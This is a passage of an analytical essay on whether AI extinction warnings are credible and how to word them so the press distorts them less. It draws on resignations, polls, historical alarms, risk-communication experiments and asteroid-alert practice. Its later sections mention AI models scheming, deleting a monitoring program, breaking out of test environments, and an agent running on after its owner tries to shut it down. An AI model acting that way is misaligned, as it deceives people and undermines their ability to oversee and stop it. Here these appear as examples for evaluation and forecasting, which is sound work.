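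It is also unclear whether a commercial motive would lead AI companies to exaggerate the danger or play it down. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may want investors to think its technology is powerful, but it has little reason to want them to think the technology will kill them. Companies that use alarm to sell more typically direct it at a rival's product. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned to frighten people about alternating current, which his rival sold, while assuring the public that his own product was safe.

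The Y2K bug is another reason to be cautious about dismissing warnings as marketing. Many consultants profited from the danger they described, but the fault in the banks' software was real.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards machines that improve themselves. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

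His departure is hard to explain as marketing. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial stake in the industry. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

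The announcement spread much further than earlier ones like it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares three resignations.

| Researcher | Company | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million |

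Even these numbers changed as people repeated them. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg at one point described the views as 100 million accounts signalling a change in public opinion. But one person can view a post several times, and many viewers may have thought it absurd.

Lichtenberg suggests that the timing was right, because Americans had already turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not show that he was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

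Coxon made two claims that need different evidence. The first is that many people at the leading laboratories think AI could kill everyone within a few years. Coxon was in a good position to know this, and colleagues backed him up. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and the company's head of alignment science put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The second claim is that these people are right. His colleagues' agreement doesn't confirm that, and his posts didn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

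Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes this distinction and complains that the media rarely do. He accepts Coxon as a witness to what laboratory staff believe, and defends him against false rumours about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. But Marcus thinks technical expertise gives people no special insight into wars or the wider world. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would have to explain how it could kill every person, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated answer.

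That is a serious objection to a forecast of extinction. It is weaker against a forecast that people would permanently lose control, because a machine could take control without killing everyone. Marcus's headline also distorts the claim it rejects. Coxon had said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is compatible with the headline's denial that it *will* do so by 2030. A 10% risk, for example, would be alarming even though everyone would probably survive.

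The usual charge is about motives, but Marcus also makes one about effects. He thinks a decade of doom talk, much of it by people outside the companies, has made the companies richer, because investors respond to each warning by putting in billions more. If so, a warning could serve as marketing even when the person who gives it wants the opposite. Marcus offers no evidence that investors reacted to the warnings rather than to the products, which improved greatly over the same period. Even if investors did react to the warnings, that would have no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

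Jones accuses reporters of repeating round numbers without asking where they came from. Linehan (2026), in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Jones's complaint is fair. The collider physicists derived their limits from supernovae and the Moon, in steps that Kent could check and correct. An AI researcher's 10% is a personal judgement with no calculation for readers to check, and reports that print it without explanation make it look like a measurement.

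### Whether the public has discounted the warnings

The polls show little sign that the public has begun to dismiss warnings about AI. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control. Roose suggested in 2024 that people had heard "wolf" too often, and Jones says the public is increasingly suspicious and no longer knows what to believe, but Jones's article also cites a finding that 89% of the public support regulation.

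None of these questions measures whether people believe those who give the warnings. Someone can want AI to slow down because of jobs, fraud or children's use of chatbots, and still think talk of extinction is nonsense. People can also both distrust AI companies and fear their products, and distrust may be part of why they want the government involved. To measure credibility, pollsters would have to name the source, such as Anthropic, university researchers or people who had resigned, and ask about the same danger each time.

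The polls Lichtenberg cites are even less direct. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried that electricity prices would rise. Other surveys found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, six months before Coxon resigned. This hostility may have made people more willing to listen to him, but they can object to noise and higher electricity bills without holding any view about superintelligence.

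At most, the figures rule out a strong cry-wolf effect, in which repeated alarms have left the public indifferent. A weaker effect is still possible. Concern might be even higher if GPT-2 had never made headlines, or a minority may have stopped listening in 2019 while everyone else became more worried as the systems improved. Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question about the same source before and after one of these episodes.

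### Y2K, colliders and older alarms

Critics also compare AI warnings to fears about earlier technologies. At a conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected trains, electricity and other inventions to end the world. The Effective Altruism Forum writer looked for evidence of such predictions and found none. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers reasonably protested after overhead wires electrocuted people. The search was informal, but it suggests that people have mistaken ordinary fears about new technology for predictions of apocalypse.

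Physicists who knew the subject almost unanimously denied that colliders could end the world, and the fear came mainly from outsiders and headlines. With AI, many of the worried people are specialists, including about half of the published researchers who answered the 2023 survey. The physicists could also point to cosmic rays, which had caused the same kind of collisions on the Earth and the stars for billions of years, whereas there is no natural precedent for a machine more intelligent than people. The comparison holds better for press coverage, since figures reported without their methods misled readers about colliders and can mislead them about AI.

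*Fear Is Not an Argument* (Lemire, 2026) reminds readers of Y2K. Daniel Lemire, an expert on software performance, calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable", though he accepts that it may be true and that people with strong credentials believe it. Programmers knew exactly what the Y2K fault was, how to repair it and on which night it would occur, so everyone could see what happened. The AI warning is harder to test because nobody can say when AI will become uncontrollable. Researchers also don't agree on a repair, so the reassuring part of the Y2K story, in which engineers found the fault and fixed it in time, doesn't apply to AI.

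Lemire's complaint applies to the broadest version of the warning, but not to every version. The claim that AI will soon be able to break into a well-protected network is specific enough to be proven wrong, and so far it hasn't been.

The political scientist John Mueller gives the longest list of past alarms, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). It begins after the First World War, when a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Soon after the Second World War, H.G. Wells declared that the end of everything we call life was close. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Fears about Japan, China and terrorism followed. In Mueller's view, AI was the only threat alarmists had left to warn about.

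This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that a catastrophe is certain. Morgenthau was wrong about that, but he may have been right to be afraid. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1979, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 0.99⁴⁷, or about 62%. The world was therefore more likely than not to survive even at that level of risk, which few people would call acceptable.

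Mueller's list also leaves out alarms that came true, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the years before COVID-19. Even his first example is only partly a false alarm, since the next European war killed tens of millions of people, although the armies hardly used the chemical weapons people had feared. A correct alarm about human extinction could never appear on such a list, because no historians would survive to record it.

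Mueller then takes comfort in a *New York Times* editorial, which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". But people seldom decide to restrain something unless somebody has persuaded them it is dangerous, so if restraint is why the bombs never fell, the alarmists deserve some of the credit. This is the preparedness paradox again, and as with Y2K, pointing it out doesn't prove the alarm was justified.

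His sharpest remark is that Morgenthau lost credibility as the years went by because he had been certain, whereas people who put the risk from AI at 10% will be able to boast, if everyone is still alive in ten years, that they were "90 percent right". A quiet decade would indeed be weak evidence against them, just as a single quiet season is weak evidence against the volcanologists of Mount Orrin. Weather forecasters also give modest probabilities, but they earn trust through hundreds of forecasts that people can check, which isn't possible with forecasts of extinction.

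People who warn about AI can make predictions that might prove them wrong. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity had appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf. That would test only whether such systems arrived on time. If they do arrive and people keep control of them, people could still disagree about whether the systems were ever dangerous, as they do about Y2K.

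## How to word and document AI warnings to limit distortion

Unlike most AI warnings, a forecast that AI capable of taking power will exist by 2035 can be proved wrong. Although experts don't write the headlines about their warnings, much of the distortion in the earlier cases started in material they did control, such as the Brookhaven review, the Erasmus website and OpenAI's email to reporters. Researchers have run experiments on a few of the choices that go into such material. For the rest, the best evidence is the experience of people who issue many warnings, especially the astronomers who track asteroids.

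### Whether to give a probability and a date

The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk from 2023 gave no probability or date, so reporters had no figures to misquote. But readers couldn't tell whether the signatories thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%, and no later event could show they were wrong.

Peter Sandman, the consultant who documented the bird flu dispute, told journalists that the signals around a number matter more than the number. To illustrate, he said that people shrug off a forecast of two to seven million deaths, but they take "as many as" to mean that this is a lot and "only" to mean that it isn't. He was not reporting the results of an experiment.

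A bigger difficulty is that a probability of AI catastrophe is a personal judgement that can change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

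These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. AI researchers gave an average answer of 16% to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no comparison group, the two researchers who ran it were the speaker and the moderator, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard. We can therefore learn little from it about the general public, and it didn't measure whether anyone trusted Soares more. But it shows that about an hour of discussion can change a newcomer's estimate considerably, which is a good reason not to report such estimates as measurements.

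The survey also shows how easily a summary can inflate a result. Its abstract gives the median estimate as 50% before the event and 70% after it. Respondents chose from ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of the median answers, "40–60%" and "60–80%". The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times.

Dates are even harder to get right, since AI developers have a poor record of judging when harms will arrive. Leaving the date out doesn't help, because readers will assume the danger is close. A calendar year is probably safer than a period. One writer changed an Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would have been much harder to do if the researcher had said "by 2036".

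### Whether to mention extinction at all

Some critics want AI researchers to stop talking about extinction because they think it distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

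The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction group rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the only sign of distraction. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

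The paper's title is more definite than this evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. They also measured individuals' views just after reading, whereas many critics worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

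In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give campaigners a reason to avoid talking about extinction. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what mobilises them, but a message can do that without making its source more believable. A researcher who is mainly worried about extinction but talks about jobs because that message polls better is misrepresenting their own view, and opponents would be entitled to point that out later.

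### How to keep the conditions attached

The Harvard survey asked audience members to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". If a report omits that condition, the result reads as a forecast that humanity will probably lose control of AI whatever governments do, which the survey didn't ask about.

The best test of whether such qualifications survive in the news comes from medicine. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues received 312 press releases from nine British press offices just before publication and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording the headline and main claims to match the evidence, so that a release about a study showing only a correlation would say that wine "may" raise the risk of cancer. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence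 explaining whether the study could prove cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the fourth, a control group, had an unimportant word replaced by a synonym. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

| Comparison | Groups as randomly assigned | Releases as actually published |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% with the suggestion, 52% without | 60% after a matching release headline, 32% otherwise |
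| News stories that explained whether the study could prove cause | 15% with the suggestion, 10% without | 20% if the release did, under 1% otherwise |
| Releases with suitably worded claims that reached the news | 55% with the suggestion, 55% without | no significant difference |

Only the middle column shows results from a fair experiment, and the effects are small. The difference was statistically significant for headlines but not for explanations. The groups' releases were similar partly because many press officers rejected the suggestions and others had already written cautious releases. The right-hand column shows larger differences, but the offices that chose careful wording may also have had more careful reporters on their mailing lists.

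When a press release contained an explicit caveat, only 20% of news stories included it. Cautious wording in the main claim was kept more often. A condition therefore belongs in the same sentence as the danger, preferably at the start, rather than in a later paragraph of limitations. Adams and colleagues also found no sign that careful releases attracted less coverage, so fear of being ignored is a poor reason to leave the condition out. But "may" adds only one word to a headline, while a condition such as "if companies let AI agents spend money without approval" takes up much more space, and nobody has run the same trial on conditions of that kind.

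### Whether to admit uncertainty

Experts often worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

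| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by a point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The range had no significant effect on either. When the researchers combined the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number slightly but made no clear difference to trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article about unemployment, and a range again did not measurably reduce trust. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't help, because readers didn't notice that it implied uncertainty.

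Openness didn't increase trust in any of the experiments, so people who issue warnings should admit uncertainty for the sake of honesty rather than to persuade. The results held for migration, a divisive subject in Britain, and people's views on migration didn't affect how they reacted to the range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in several countries. Ranges slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, and a follow-up found much the same for projections.

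A government statistician's range comes from a sample survey and a standard formula, but when nine AI researchers give estimates between 2% and 40%, the range shows how much they disagree, and all nine could be wrong. The larger uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind their numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test this kind of uncertainty and recommended it for future research. A range is still better than a vague disclaimer, as LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment also suggests, but whoever issues the warning should say that the range consists of opinions.

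### How far to reassure

In *Y2K*, a two-page list for organisations preparing for the year 2000, Sandman (1999) advised them to reassure people less than they were tempted to. He described a "seesaw" on which people become more alarmed when officials sound calm and calmer when officials sound concerned. Reassurance might work for a while, he wrote, but people who expect no problem at all are outraged by a small one. He advised organisations to test their repairs in public and let early failures show, because later successes would then be easier to believe. He also told them to describe the worst case in detail and follow it with a more likely one.

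This is an experienced consultant's professional judgement, and he cited no experiment for it. The earlier cases give it mixed support. The *New York Times* editorial board turned against Ron Fouchier partly because he switched from alarm to reassurance. But when scientists' early assurances about the origin of COVID-19 turned out to be too strong, the Democrats who had believed them lost little confidence in scientists.

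Sandman's advice about the worst case also carries a risk. He told journalists that, on a scale of danger from one to nine, most coverage alternates between a source who says three and one who says seven, and the seven gets more attention. Someone who describes a worst case should therefore expect to see it in the headline. Putting its probability in the same sentence might help a little.

An AI company has more reason than most to resist the urge to reassure people. If it announces that its new model is safe, one serious accident will discredit the announcement. A narrower statement, such as "in 500 tests the model never copied itself to another computer", remains true after an accident of a different kind.

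### How asteroid astronomers changed their warnings

On 11 March 1998, Brian Marsden, who directed the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028. An accompanying press sheet gave a "small" chance that it would hit. The next day the story made headlines around the world, and by that evening Marsden had withdrawn the warning.

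The public was told that newly found photographs from 1990 had removed the danger. Chapman (1998) writes in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that the danger had never existed, because the observations Marsden already had were enough to rule out a collision. Marsden had not checked the result with colleagues, and nobody else could do the full calculation because he had a policy of keeping other astronomers' data to himself for a month. Once he released the data, several astronomers found within hours that the chance of a collision was practically zero. Chapman was one of Marsden's sternest critics. Marsden later disputed parts of this account and maintained that the announcement was vital because it prompted people to search for old photographs. *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* puts more of the blame on the press release, since the technical notice on its own was standard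 procedure.

In 1999 astronomers adopted the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid from 0 (virtually no chance of a collision) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). They also debated whether to keep possible collisions secret and decided to publish what they knew. Critics soon complained that the scale frightened people. According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, the astronomers responded by rewriting the descriptions without changing the calculations, and publicised the revision in 2005. Objects at levels 2 to 4, previously described as "meriting concern", were now described as "meriting attention by astronomers".

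The new wording made the same risk sound smaller, which could be called attenuation, but it also added information that the old wording lacked. For example, the level 1 description in The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale* includes the expectation that new observations will very likely move the object to level 0. The NASA manager Donald Yeomans had complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. A withdrawal no longer looks like a blunder if the public was told in the first announcement that it was likely.

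Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the new practice. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024 and soon calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city.

| Date | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 27 January 2025 | 1% |
| 6 February | 1.8% |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA) or 2.8% (European Space Agency) |
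| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The rise looks like a growing danger followed by an embarrassing retreat, but it follows from simple geometry. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line. Better observations then shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres, and the Earth is still on it:

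13,000 / 420,000 ≈ 3.1%

The chance of a collision rose from about 1% to 3.1% because astronomers ruled out two-thirds of the places the asteroid might go, all of which were misses. The asteroid itself is no closer to a collision. If the next observations shorten the line of possible positions again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. (In real calculations, some points on the line are more likely than others.) The original 1% wasn't too low, because there was only about a one in three chance that the Earth would still be on the shorter line, and a third of 3.1% is about 1%.

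The astronomers explained in advance how the estimate might change. On 4 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) presented simulations showing that it would probably drop below 0.1% but could pass 20% in the worst case. Two days later, the European Space Agency (ESA) told readers of its blog to expect the figure to rise and then fall. When the figure peaked, ESA (2025) explained again that a rise was normal.

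They had also fixed the problem of unchecked results. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) reports that three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the odds of impact independently, and that a 1% chance automatically triggered official notices. At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed observations. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) also stresses the value of public image archives, where anyone could search for earlier sightings.

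These accounts come mostly from the people who handled the response, and they don't measure whether public trust in astronomers rose or fell afterwards. Good practice also didn't prevent colourful headlines. *Scientific American* ran an article titled *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, although the asteroid was never going to hit.

AI researchers can copy astronomers' habit of announcing in advance how an estimate might change, but the rest of astronomers' practice is harder to copy. Astronomers all use the same laws of motion, so they can turn observations into a probability that rivals will reproduce. AI researchers have no accepted way to get from a test result to a chance of catastrophe. Astronomers also share their measurements, while AI companies keep their strongest models private, much as Marsden kept his data private. A few weeks of observation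 usually settle whether an asteroid will hit on a given date, but more evidence about AI may leave experts as divided as before.

### Who checks the evidence

Much of the evidence for AI warnings now comes from tests in which a model seems to deceive its users or evade control. Researchers call this "scheming" when the model secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have been naming the water and then the bird, but some people took the signs for an invented word. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying and responding to his teachers.

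Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the researchers should be trying to prove. They do not conclude that AI systems can't scheme.

A control condition can change the meaning of a result. Suppose a model deletes a monitoring program in 12 of 100 test runs, which a journalist might report as "AI disables its own oversight." The researchers then repeat the test with an unimportant program in place of the monitor, and the model deletes that in 11 of 100 runs. The model is probably careless with files, which could still be dangerous, but the result isn't evidence of a plan to escape oversight.

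The comparison with apes has limits. AI researchers can rerun a test under slightly different conditions as often as their budget allows, whereas Terrace could raise Nim only once. Rare behaviour also matters more in AI. An ape that produces one real sentence in 10,000 attempts hasn't learned a language, but a model that sabotages one task in 10,000 could do serious damage if companies use it for millions of tasks.

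Outsiders can check such tests only if the companies give them access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

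These arrangements are much better than a company's unsupported word but weaker than the asteroid system, in which any competent astronomer can repeat the calculation without asking permission. The companies let the examiners in and help decide what they examine, and METR works with both companies. A delay could also matter a great deal if a company releases the model in the meantime. Evaluators could make redactions less suspicious by marking each one and stating whether it affects their conclusions.

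There is also a limit to what any examiner can confirm. METR's staff may be able to establish that a model broke out of a test environment in 3 of 200 runs, but not that the chance of human extinction is 10%. A press release that described both figures as "independently evaluated" would wrongly give the extinction estimate the credibility of the test result.

### What to say when nothing happens

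On 24 February 2025, the asteroid network formally ended the alert with IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), which named the asteroid and the date, gave the new probability of 0.004%, and stated that there was no significant potential for an impact. The next day, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explained why the estimate had risen and fallen. A 4% chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon. A year later, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that new observations had ruled this out too.

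AI warnings are rarely followed by a clear account of how they turned out, and neither was the Y2K warning, so critics and supporters supply their own. To avoid this, people who issue a warning should publish a follow-up on a date announced in advance. It should state whether the condition in the warning was met, because the forecast is untested if it wasn't. If people took precautions, the follow-up should also give any evidence that the precautions made a difference.

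Few people are likely to read the follow-up. The press lost interest in RHIC before the errors in its safety review came to light, and an uneventful outcome is less interesting than an error. But the follow-up gives the warner a dated record to point to if someone brings up the old warning years later.

This works only for warnings that can expire. Nobody will be able to announce that the chance of losing control of AI has fallen to 0.004%, because there will always be a newer model. People worried about that outcome can instead forecast smaller events that should happen before it.

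### One warning rewritten

Suppose the fictional Calder Institute is about to announce: "AI agents could soon become impossible to switch off." It might write this instead:

> If the large cloud companies keep letting AI agents rent computers without a person's approval, we estimate a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2029, an agent will keep running for at least a week after its owner tries to shut it down. This estimate is based on the judgement of our nine forecasters, whose answers ranged from 5% to 30%. We will count a case only if an outside investigator confirms it from computer records. If the companies start requiring approval before the end of 2029, we will record the forecast as untested. We will publish the outcome in January 2030.

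This version is longer and duller, but readers can find every part of the claim and check it later. A headline could still change or drop any part.

| Part | Rewritten warning | What a headline could turn it into |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | an agent runs for a week after its owner tries to stop it | "AI escapes human control" |
| Condition | cloud companies keep renting to agents without approval | nothing |
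| Probability | 15%, with answers from 5% to 30% | "could", or "up to 30%" |
| Date | by 31 December 2029 | "soon" |
| Test | an outside investigator confirms it from records | nothing |

The condition and the test are the easiest to leave out, because a headline makes sense without them. The institute could suggest its own headline, such as "15% risk of AI agent defying shutdown by 2030 if rentals go unchecked". This keeps the probability, the date and a rough version of the condition, but it omits the test and the range, and an editor may still cut everything after "shutdown".

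The institute would also learn little if a single event it had forecast did not happen. But if it published 20 such forecasts about unrelated events, each with a 15% chance, and the forecasts were accurate, about three of the events should happen. The chance that none would is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so if none did, that would be a good reason to trust the institute less, however the press had covered the forecasts.
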